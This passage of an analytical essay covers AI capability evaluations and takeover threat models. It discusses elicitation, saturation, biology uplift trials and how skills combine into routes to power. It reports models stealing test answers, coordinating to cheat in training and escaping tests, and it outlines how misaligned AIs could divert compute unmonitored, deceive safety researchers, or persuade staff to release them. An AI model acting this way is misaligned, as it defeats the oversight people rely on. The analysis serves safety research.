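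Political strategy is harder to score. Forecasting, which Shevlane and colleagues suggested as one sign of it, at least has a clear measure, the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

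However, a model can easily be good at forecasting but bad at political strategy, or the reverse. It might predict elections very well but be unable to win one. Political strategy means changing what will happen, which includes finding out what people want, making deals they will keep and knowing when to betray them. A skilled strategist might even look worse at forecasting if the best predictions rely on statistics and the strategist relies on personal knowledge of a few people.

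Testers could instead have models and people bargain and form alliances in a simulated contest. Politics involves a lot of luck, so measuring skill would take many contests. With seven equally skilled players, each would win about 14% of the time, and testers would need roughly a hundred contests to tell reliably that a model's true rate was 25% rather than 14%. They could run that many if all the other players were AI models, but a model might then learn to beat other models and not people. With human players, a hundred contests that each last several weeks would be slow and expensive, and players who met the same model repeatedly would start to recognise its tricks.

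Asking experts to grade written plans would be much cheaper, but they can only judge whether a plan looks good, and a very persuasive model may be able to make a bad plan look good. Using another model as the grader wouldn't obviously help, because models were poor at scoring arguments in METR's tests. For now, a low score on planning or politics would offer little reassurance, and a developer would do better to limit what its models can do unsupervised for months at a time.

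## What can a test result show about danger in the world?

Testers can conclude more from a pass than from a fail. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a system has the capability, which gives testers a lower bound on what it can do. A failure doesn't give them an upper bound, because someone with better tools or more time may be able to make the same model do more.

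To conclude that a model is safe because it failed a test of a dangerous skill, a developer has to assume three more things: that the testers thought of the route by which the model could do harm, that the test measures something the model would need on that route, and that the testers got the model's best performance. If each assumption has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is 73%. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation can't work well unless developers explicitly state the assumptions behind their tests. Outsiders can then see where to look for mistakes.

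A pass takes fewer assumptions to interpret than a failure, though the testers do have to rule out that the model found the answers somewhere instead of working them out. A pass is strong evidence of a skill but weaker evidence of danger, because it doesn't show how well the skill carries over to other settings. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles, it will probably solve about 60% of further puzzles drawn from the same set, but nobody can tell from that score how well it would do against a bank.

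### What twelve runs can show

Suppose that every run of a test has the same chance of success, p, and that the runs are independent. The chance of 12 successes in 12 runs is p¹². The lowest plausible value of p, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

A model with 12 successes in 12 runs, like GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, therefore has a true success rate above about 78% under the conditions of the test. (The earlier figure of 74% came from a two-sided interval, which allows for a 2.5% error at each end.) For a model that fails all 12 runs, the highest plausible value is

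(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

The lower bound of 78% is more useful than the upper bound of 22%, because any success rate above 78% is alarming. A rate below 22% could be zero or one in five, and an attacker who succeeds one time in five and can keep trying will soon get in. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

These calculations only deal with luck. They would give the same 22% if the testers had forgotten to connect the model to the network.

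### Scores that are too low

Weak elicitation is the most common reason a score understates what a model can do. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave a leading model for hacking tasks. Its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate, so an attacker who had it could make seven or eight attempts with the tokens previously needed for one.

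On a public test of software engineering, AISI found that new models with basic tools have historically scored below the previous generation's best model with the best tools. A developer that tested its new model with only basic tools might conclude that it was no better than what people already had. AISI's latest results show some signs that this gap is closing. But AISI thinks its tests may generally understate what models can do, partly because it often can't train the models further and doesn't use as much computing power as it could.

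How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on how often the test would miss the skill. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a dangerous skill, and that a model without the skill always fails the test. If poor elicitation would hide the skill 40% of the time, then after a failure the chance that the model has it is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

If better elicitation would miss the skill only 5% of the time, the same failure lowers the chance that the model has the skill to about 5%. A score of zero from one company could therefore be fairly reassuring, while the same score from another is hardly reassuring at all. Readers can tell the difference only if the companies describe how hard they tried to elicit the skill.

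### Scores that are too high

Scores can also overstate a skill. The answers to public tests tend to end up online and then in training data, which is why OpenAI replaced ExploitBench's flaws with newer ones after Astra's perfect score. A model can also steal the answers, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Their high score was a misleading measure of how well they could do the test's tasks, but the break-in was itself impressive hacking.

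A test's format can make it too easy even if nothing has leaked. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to a set of biology research questions, requires models to write their own answers and, for some tasks, find the relevant files or sources themselves. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the type of task. The drop came from removing the help that the earlier format had given, not from any loss of knowledge in the models.

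Many tests also leave out whoever would resist. Zero Energy had no security team, and the persuasion experiments delivered an audience that a propagandist would have to find. The effect can be large. Suppose an attack takes 15 hours and a security team has a 10% chance of noticing it in any given hour. The attack then goes unnoticed with probability

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21%,

so a model that succeeds every time on an undefended network might succeed only a fifth of the time on a defended one. If the next model needs only 5 hours, its chance rises to 59%. Speed hardly matters in a test without defenders, and it could matter a great deal outside one.

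Some errors come from the grading. In *FUSE* (2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics, used an AI model as the judge, and checked a sample of its scores against those of three human experts. The judge mostly ranked the answers in the same order as the experts, but its scores were too high. On a 100-point scale, it overrated how well models resisted attempts to trick them by about 24 points, and how harmful their answers were once they complied by about 18. Jin and colleagues sensibly use the judge only to rank models, but a capability threshold is a fixed level, and a ranking can't show whether a model has reached it.

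Companies can also choose which scores to publish. After OpenAI raised some of Astra's published scores in September, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts suspected "benchmaxxing", which means re-running a test under different conditions to get the highest score. This can raise the published score even if the conditions make no difference, because scores vary by luck. If the standard deviation between runs is about 3 points, the best of five runs will on average be about 3.5 points above the average score.

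Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Fortune that OpenAI hadn't stated how many items were in one of its internal tests. The number matters because a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way if the test has 20 questions, but less than 2 points if it has 2,000.

A score is also doubtful when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports increased signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra.

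### When every model passes

A test stops being informative once every new model gets nearly everything right. Testers call this saturation. Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, warned in 2026 that evaluations meant to be challenging for years are now "saturated in months" (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

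Companies can no longer cite low scores on biology tests as reassurance. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. To find out whether such a model can help a beginner do the work, researchers have to run trials with beginners in a laboratory.

### Writing a protocol and doing the work

Researchers have now done this, and the result was very different from what the written tests suggested. The two biology studies that CSIS compares are a protocol study from AISI's trends report and a trial by the research group Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in detail.

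| | AISI's protocol study | Active Site's laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Non-experts | 153 people with minimal laboratory experience |
| Comparison | A frontier model, or the internet alone | The internet plus frontier models, or the internet alone |
| Task | Write a protocol | Complete three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks |
| Result | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) | 4 of 77 people (5.2%) succeeded with AI, 5 of 76 (6.6%) without |

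AISI grades protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. It checked the scale by having some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory. A "feasible" rating is therefore meaningful, but it applies only to the written protocol, not to the person who wrote it.

In Active Site's trial, researchers randomly assigned participants to the two groups and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants were trained only in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use AI models. The models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

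The trial found no significant effect, but it could not rule out a large one. Its 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Still, the trial does rule out a benefit in the laboratory as large as the one on paper. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as it did for writing a protocol, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 25%, and around 19 people in the AI group would have finished instead of 4. Most of the advantage on paper evidently didn't carry over to the laboratory.

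The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Using a pooled analysis, the researchers also estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval for that estimate includes no effect. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

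One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes a kind of skill that text can't convey. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that novices are bad at getting useful information out of the models. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices only on computer-based tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

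It isn't clear that using the models more would have helped. AISI says that in its laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the one core task that many people completed and didn't find it.

A third explanation is that the models' advice was often wrong, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis published in November by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. The reanalysis drew on the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with a planning step that needed only a computer. In the AI group, many of the 56 people originally counted as requesting the right materials had also requested wrong ones, and by the reanalysis only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. Only 12 of the 56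 went on to succeed, so the original count had made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

Of the 29 people who got the planning right, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56. This difference may overstate how much correct planning helps, because those people may have been more careful at everything else. The 2025 models also made mistakes here that 2026 models no longer make, so the trial's result may already be out of date and isn't good evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

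Even a large effect in a laboratory would not translate directly into danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is only an opinion, but one would expect danger to increase less than skill if an attacker also needs materials, equipment and a reason to attack.

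### What better evidence would repair

**Limit evaluations** match the real harm more closely than easy tests do, and they remain informative after the easy tests saturate. Active Site's trial is close to the kind Karnofsky proposed, but it supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so it left out some of what a real attacker would have to do. CSIS points out that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce classified networks or real crises, and shouldn't try to, given how often models have recently escaped from tests.

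Limit evaluations are also slow. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during that time. The $1.9 million cost was less of an obstacle, since one of the leading sets of biology questions cost an estimated $2.9 million. In the METR post, one of the trial's authors proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quick tests used for each new model can be trusted. This works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, but not for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

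Repeated testing with better tools addresses weak elicitation and outdated results. Each round can raise the lower bound on what a model can do, but no round can rule out a further increase in the next. Repetition also makes some problems worse, because every reuse of a test is another chance for its answers to leak, and a company that runs many versions and reports the best one will overstate its model's skill.

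**Expert assessment** helps with leaked answers and saturation, because an expert can invent a problem that no model has seen and notice when a model has solved it by cheating. Experts can also correct an AI judge that marks too generously. But they don't reliably predict what happens outside their own tests. Before Active Site's results came out, subject-matter experts and people with strong forecasting records expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Both estimates were too high, and the large benefit they expected from AI didn't appear.

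**Incident data** is the only one of these that includes real defenders and victims, and people who didn't agree to take part. It can also reveal things nobody thought to test, which a pass rate on a hacking test would miss. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, some of OpenAI's models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI found out when the coordination caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the models had rebuilt their channel of communication.

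Incident data include only the incidents that people notice. Five reported AI break-ins would mean about fifty in total if defenders detect a tenth of them, and about five hundred if they detect a hundredth. A model that is good at hiding would have fewer recorded incidents than a clumsy one. For small and frequent harms, such as fraud, investigators can partly correct for the undercount by auditing a random sample of cases. They can't do that for a harm that has never happened, and if the harm can't be reversed, the first incident would come too late to be useful as data.

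## How do separate skills combine into the power to take over?

Even perfect tests of every skill would not show how close an AI is to being able to take over, because a takeover would probably need several skills and there may be several ways to do it.

Suppose one route to power needs hacking, planning and persuasion, and the chance that next year's best model is good enough is 50% for each. If the three are independent, the chance that it is good enough at all of them is 0.5³ = 12.5%. If they rise together, so that a model good enough at one is good enough at the others, the chance is 50%. Now suppose there are four such routes, each with a 12.5% chance of being open and all independent. The chance that at least one is open is

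1 − (1 − 0.125)⁴ ≈ 41%.

People who agree on how likely an AI is to gain each skill can still disagree widely about how likely takeover is. Their estimates depend on how many routes to takeover they consider and whether they expect an AI to gain the skills together.

Within a route, the weakest skill matters most. A model with a 95% chance of being good enough at hacking, 95% at planning and 5% at persuasion has a 4.5% chance of being good enough at all three. Perfect hacking would barely change that, but increasing the chance for persuasion to 50% would bring it to 45%.

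### Sotala's many routes

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls an account of a disaster conjunctive if several conditions must all hold for the disaster to happen, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. Carlsmith's argument, with its six premises, is conjunctive. Real disasters can mix the two. For example, one might happen if conditions A and B both hold, or if C does.

Sotala (2016) argues in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI could gain power by several routes, each of which could be enough, so humans would have to block all of them. This is a reply to critics, who often object that takeover stories depend on a series of unlikely events in which the AI escapes, becomes powerful and avoids detection while doing so. An AI might suddenly gain power because cheap hardware was already available when the right program appeared, because machines designed ever faster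 machines, or because AIs designed ever cleverer AIs. Or people might gradually hand over work to AI systems until the systems ran large parts of society.

An AI might not have to escape. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that its makers might release it to make money or because they trusted it. It could also stay officially confined to advising a company, yet be in control because its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

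Sotala is right that refuting one story doesn't refute the others. But counting routes exaggerates the danger if they share a step. Suppose all four routes above need the same planning skill, at 50%, and each also needs two skills of its own. Each route still has a 12.5% chance, but the chance that at least one is open falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.75⁴) ≈ 34%.

If every route to takeover required the same skill, and an AI had only a 5% chance of succeeding at it, its total chance of taking over could not exceed 5%, however many routes there were. Defenders therefore gain most by blocking what the routes have in common. The faster routes plausibly all require avoiding detection, though a gradual handover that everybody can see does not.

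Not every skill is necessary, because lacking one rules out only the routes that need it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to multiplying all the risk factors together, because a single zero then makes the whole risk zero. An AI that can't keep itself running might still do lasting damage with one action, and an AI with no direct access to tools might do harm through people who act on its advice.

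### Why steady progress can look sudden

The same multiplication applies to the steps of a plan. AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones has 32 steps. If every step has to succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance of finishing is p³².

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 97.5% | 44% |
| 99% | 72% |

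The error rate halves with each row in the first four rows. If it halved once a year, testers who counted only finished attacks would see almost none during the first year, then two years later see a model that succeeded nearly half the time. Testers who also recorded how far each run got would see the improvement coming.

A small improvement in reliability at each step can double the number of attacks an AI completes. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard, this would correspond to a rise in reliability from about 96.3% to 98.4% per step, though ten runs are too few for such precise figures.

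As with the earlier 100-step plan, a model can succeed despite mistakes if it repairs them. On a 32-step plan, a model with a 95% chance of getting each step right finishes 72% of the time if it repairs four fifths of its errors, compared with 19% if it repairs none.

Some mistakes can't be repaired, though. Once a security team has spotted an intruder, the intruder can't undo that by correcting its code. Suppose the 95% model can repair every error that nobody notices, but any error that people notice ends the attack. The model finishes 85% of the time if people notice one error in ten, and 44% of the time if they notice half. A test without defenders can therefore make error correction look more valuable than it would be in a real attempt.

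How much the last few percentage points of reliability matter also depends on the task. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless until it is almost perfectly reliable, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate could be transformative. An AI searching for software flaws could likewise benefit from a low success rate, but one openly defying its developer would probably need to be almost perfectly reliable.

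### Trading one skill for another

An AI that is bad at one skill may be able to use another. Suppose it needs computers outside its developer's control, and has a 40% chance of getting them by hacking, a 30% chance of earning the money to rent them and a 20% chance of persuading someone to provide them. If these chances are independent and it can try all three, its chance of getting the computers is

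1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 66%.

A tester who measured only hacking would put it at 40%.

An AI could use one skill to make up for another in many other ways. It can pay an expert for work it can't do, persuade someone to reveal a password it couldn't get by hacking, or hack to steal money it couldn't earn by running a shop. Sotala concludes that many combinations of skills could be equally dangerous, including some that nobody has thought of.

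A low score on one skill is reassuring only if no other skill could achieve the same result. For example, a developer that relies on its model being bad at hacking to keep it contained should also ask whether the model could persuade an employee to let it out.

Sienicki and Sienicki show that adding options can't make an AI's best available plan worse, provided that the new options take no time or resources and nothing else changes. In practice, getting money or human help to make up for a missing skill takes time and may provoke a response. If an AI hires ten people and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only about 60%.

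Other obstacles can't be overcome by skill alone. CSIS notes that a biological weapon still requires materials and propaganda still requires a platform. An AI could try to buy the materials, but its success would depend partly on whether the supplier checked the order. Such checks can work even if testers have underestimated the AI's skills.

### TakeOverBench

Few accounts explain how these skills might combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) identifies a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current capabilities to threatening humanity.

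TakeOverBench, a website launched in January 2026 (Otto, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*), tries to connect test scores to such accounts. The site, run by the campaign groups Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, starts from the nine dangerous capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues, looks for a public benchmark for each, and links the capabilities to four takeover scenarios.

| How AI takes over | Capabilities the site lists as required |
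|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offense, self-proliferation and three more |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offense, self-proliferation and two more |
| Self-improvement | AI development |
| Collusion between AIs in powerful positions | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, political strategy |

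Three of the four scenarios in the map need both situational awareness and long-horizon planning, so they are far from independent. A model that couldn't plan would be unable to carry out any of the three.

TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* describes self-improvement as a process that leads to autonomy, resources and influence. The AI still needs other skills to take over, but it gets them through AI development, which is why the scenario seems to need only that one skill. The AI would also need a lot of computing power, and people would have to not stop it. The collusion scenario also has a short list of skills, but that is because humans have already put the AIs in charge of things.

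The site's central claim is that scenarios like these become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities. This is hard to assess without knowing how capable an AI must be in each area. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that no benchmark alone can establish that AI has crossed an existential threshold, because someone must also explain why safeguards would fail. Even if the site's claim is true, the scenarios could remain very unlikely.

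In April 2026, TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* listed scores of 85% for situational awareness, 68% for self-proliferation, 55% for hacking and 12% for long-horizon planning. The product of these scores, about 4%, doesn't measure how close AI was to a takeover, because the four benchmarks don't share a scale and a score of 55% on hacking puzzles is not a 55% chance of being good enough at hacking. Even the conclusion that planning was the weakest skill depends on what the makers of each benchmark chose to count as 100%.

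Some of the benchmarks are also poor measures of the skills they represent. The site measures political strategy with a test of forecasting, which is a different skill, and persuasion with MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to get another to say a particular word. Its list has no benchmark for deception. Several scores were also old. The self-proliferation score came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the persuasion score from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the site had not updated either score for 13 months.

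TakeOverBench shows the age of each score and warns that a benchmark may not perfectly reflect the capability it represents. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* explains that the project doesn't create tests, but only tracks existing ones and links them to threat models. The site is best used as a list of what testers still need to measure, rather than as an estimate of how soon an AI could take over.

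### Would one general score do?

If skills mostly rise together, a single score might be simpler than a list and nearly as informative. There is good evidence that many do. Lewis observes that AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on different parts of an IQ test.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this pattern into a general index, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

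score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once, so the index can compare models that never took the same test.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale. On a benchmark with α = 5, that would raise a model's score from 20% to 80% in one year, which is another way steady progress can look sudden.

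The index predicts individual scores fairly well. Its average R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. It also predicted METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85. If the skills needed for a takeover are this closely linked, the chance that an AI has all three skills in the opening example is closer to 50% than to 12.5%. The objection to naming skills would then be a reason for more concern, because no lagging skill would hold the others back.

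But the 38 benchmarks probably lean towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The index's good fit to them doesn't show that skill at making money, manipulating people or avoiding detection improves at the same pace. Even among ordinary benchmarks, Claude models did better than the index predicted at coding, while Gemini models did better on a test involving images.

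The skills most relevant to a takeover look even more uneven. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Epoch AI's general index but came 12th at running a simulated vending machine. GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at breaking into systems but hardly better at evading detection. CSIS expects most capabilities to develop less evenly than hacking has.

Averaging a model's skills hides how uneven they are. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of being good enough at each of three skills, and another has chances of 95%, 50% and 5%. Both average 50%. The even model has a 12.5% chance of being good enough for a route that needs all three skills, and the uneven model has about a 2.4% chance. If a route needs only the uneven model's best skill, that model has a 95% chance and the even one has a 50% chance.

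The index is also more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them. The size of a gap depends on the shape of curve that Epoch assumes, and other curves can fit the data about as well. According to Lewis, the index first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, because Epoch changed the scale. That change is harmless in itself, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

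This affects the dispute over whether AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and noted that METR's time horizons also accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Lewis thinks the index and the time horizons could agree because of a shared flaw in measurement, since people design benchmarks to tell current models apart.

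Ho and colleagues used invented data to test how well their method detects acceleration. Under realistic conditions, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed. That error rate is tolerable if an alarm only leads developers to rerun their tests of particular skills, but the method would be a poor basis for deciding that a model can't hack.

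### Training compute

An even simpler measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Unlike skill test results, a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test. It has also tracked capability over the long run. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

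Compute is a much weaker guide to an individual model's capabilities. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the models below 10²⁶ included some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had often overestimated the compute. A regulator would have been wrong to assume that any model below 10²⁶ was well behind the leaders.

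The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" means the strongest models may have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods could match it with about 10²⁶. The disclosure therefore doesn't show that the most dangerous skills already take little computing power to train, but it does suggest that the amount needed is closer to what unmonitored clusters can supply than many people thought.

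The margin also shrinks as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a still faster rate for developers catching up with an existing model. A commenter objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The objection is fair if the result is used to estimate progress at the frontier. But if the first model with a dangerous skill is inefficient, others may be able to copy the skill with much less compute.

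OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in method. However, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches models skills such as writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On the original scale used by Ho and colleagues, the gap was 0.74 units, or about 16 months of progress at the frontier. A limit on loss alone would not have distinguished between the two models, and would have encouraged developers to focus more on reinforcement learning.

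A compute cutoff could still determine which developers have to run skill tests, as long as it keeps falling. If the compute needed to reach a given level of general capability falls sixfold each year, a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 3 × 10²⁴ within two years to catch equally capable models.

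## Which skills matter most for a takeover?

Testers can't run a limit evaluation of every skill for every new model, so they have to decide which skills to test hardest. People who worry about takeover disagree about whether AI research, hacking, persuasion, strategy, factories or weapons should come first, and some doubt that a lack of skill is what prevents a takeover.

### AI research

An AI that was good enough at AI research could use that skill to acquire any others it lacked. In *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace gives the example of an AI that uses its research skills to build its own social skills. Karnofsky made AI research one of his six tripwires even though research harms nobody by itself, so the danger has to come from what it leads to.

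One member of Grace's reading group thought a self-improving AI might learn only AI research until its design was finished, and learn other skills afterwards. This would be more efficient if each redesign wiped out what the AI had learned. The AI would then do badly on tests of hacking and persuasion until shortly before it became very good at both. Companies don't build models this way today, since they train each one on many skills at once. But a low score on persuasion is only evidence about the current model, and a model that speeds up research makes the next one arrive sooner.

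Grace asked the group which ability they would build first if each new one took about a year. At that pace, a developer could test for each new skill before the next arrived, and AI research would be one of several skills that mattered. If new skills arrived a week apart, AI research would be almost the only one that mattered.

AI research isn't the only skill an AI could use to gain others. Another member pointed out that a brilliant manipulator could get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI with a lot of money and ordinary social skills could probably do the same. That is true, but relying on human researchers would be slower, and automated research is frightening mostly because it is fast. A better objection is that research can't supply everything. Military secrets aren't in the training data, physical trial and error takes time, and a competing project might succeed first.

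### Hacking from the inside

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, is most worried about what happens inside an AI company that has automated its own research. AIs would then write nearly all the code, perhaps including the code that monitors them. He argued in early 2025 that misaligned AIs could run a "rogue deployment," using some of the company's computers for work that nobody monitors. They could also mislead staff about what code had run, and tamper with the training of later models so that those models shared their goals.

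The AIs could gain a large research workforce by diverting a small share of their work. Suppose the company has the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a human, so that together they do as much work as a million people. If the AIs diverted 1% of that, they would have the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, and the staff would only see their own projects finish about 1% later.

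These AIs would already have legitimate access to the network, so they would need to be good at hiding a side project from their employer, a quite different skill from breaking into Zero Energy. The lack of progress on evasion in Irregular's tests is somewhat reassuring, but less so if the company also leaves the monitoring to AIs.

Greenblatt finds it plausible that the first company to automate its research could protect itself during the early stages with precautions designed to work even against a hostile AI, particularly if the company went somewhat slower than it could. He is sceptical that these precautions would hold against far more capable AIs that were all working against the company.

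Diverted computing power also gives the AIs no control over anyone outside the company. They would still need a way to use it to gain that control, and hacking plays only a supporting part in most of the ways Greenblatt describes. The AIs might invent superior weapons, manipulate people, build their own industry or take command of a robot army.

The story he thinks may be the most plausible involves hardly any attack. The AIs behave well, help cure diseases and run factories, while secretly falsifying the safety research that might expose them. People are delighted and keep giving them more to run. By the time humans become an obstacle, the AIs already control the armies. The decisive skill in this story is deceiving safety researchers for years.

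### Persuasion

An AI might not need general intelligence to be dangerously persuasive. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, imagined chatbots, systems that choose what people read, and coaches that follow a conversation and suggest what to say next. A company with records of millions of conversations could learn which approach works on which kind of person, which no human persuader has the time or data to do. Kokotajlo called the argument speculative, and expected the tools to improve gradually while people's defences improved too.

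Gradual improvement could still matter a lot. If a tool helps one ideology spread 10% better than its rivals in each round of recruitment, then after 25 rounds it will have grown by a factor of

1.1²⁵ ≈ 11

relative to them. In practice the rivals would probably get the same tools, or the ideology would run out of people who were willing to listen.

Kokotajlo worried most that people would use the tools on themselves. Movements would use them to make their own members more loyal as well as to recruit outsiders, which would probably leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies. Society would then be worse at noticing and solving problems, including dangerous AI.

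Kokotajlo also gave an example that he considered very unrealistic. People program a tool to persuade them to maximise the number of paperclips, then try it on themselves as a joke. It works, so they keep using it to stay convinced, and set out to conquer the world for the sake of paperclips. The AI in this story has no plans of its own, and humans do all the fighting and organising. Kokotajlo did think that people would happily use such tools to strengthen beliefs they already held.

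One commenter replied that nobody could spread a love of paperclips like this, because people promoting more normal values would have the same tools and a more attractive message. Another thought Kokotajlo was describing a way for some humans to gain power over others, which isn't what people usually mean by AI takeover. Kokotajlo agreed that the post's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", was a mistake. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than traditional AI alignment.

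Later evidence supports him on timing, since AI can already beat professional persuaders in text conversations but still struggles to run a real shop at a profit. There is less support for the idea that people stay converted, because most of the effect on their opinions fades within months.

An AI might also need to persuade only a few people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that modestly superhuman persuasion could be enough if the AI aimed it at the leaders of AI companies. These leaders tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like everyone else, are biased in favour of things they helped create. But the experiments measure shifts in average opinion, not whether an AI can get one chosen person to do one specific thing. A company's leader would also have to win the support of colleagues, a board and perhaps a government.

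### Strategy and allies

Karnofsky thinks planning and coordination matter most when an AI acts against its makers. This view is easy to defend, because the other skills are of limited use to an AI that doesn't know whom to approach, when to avoid attention and when to act.

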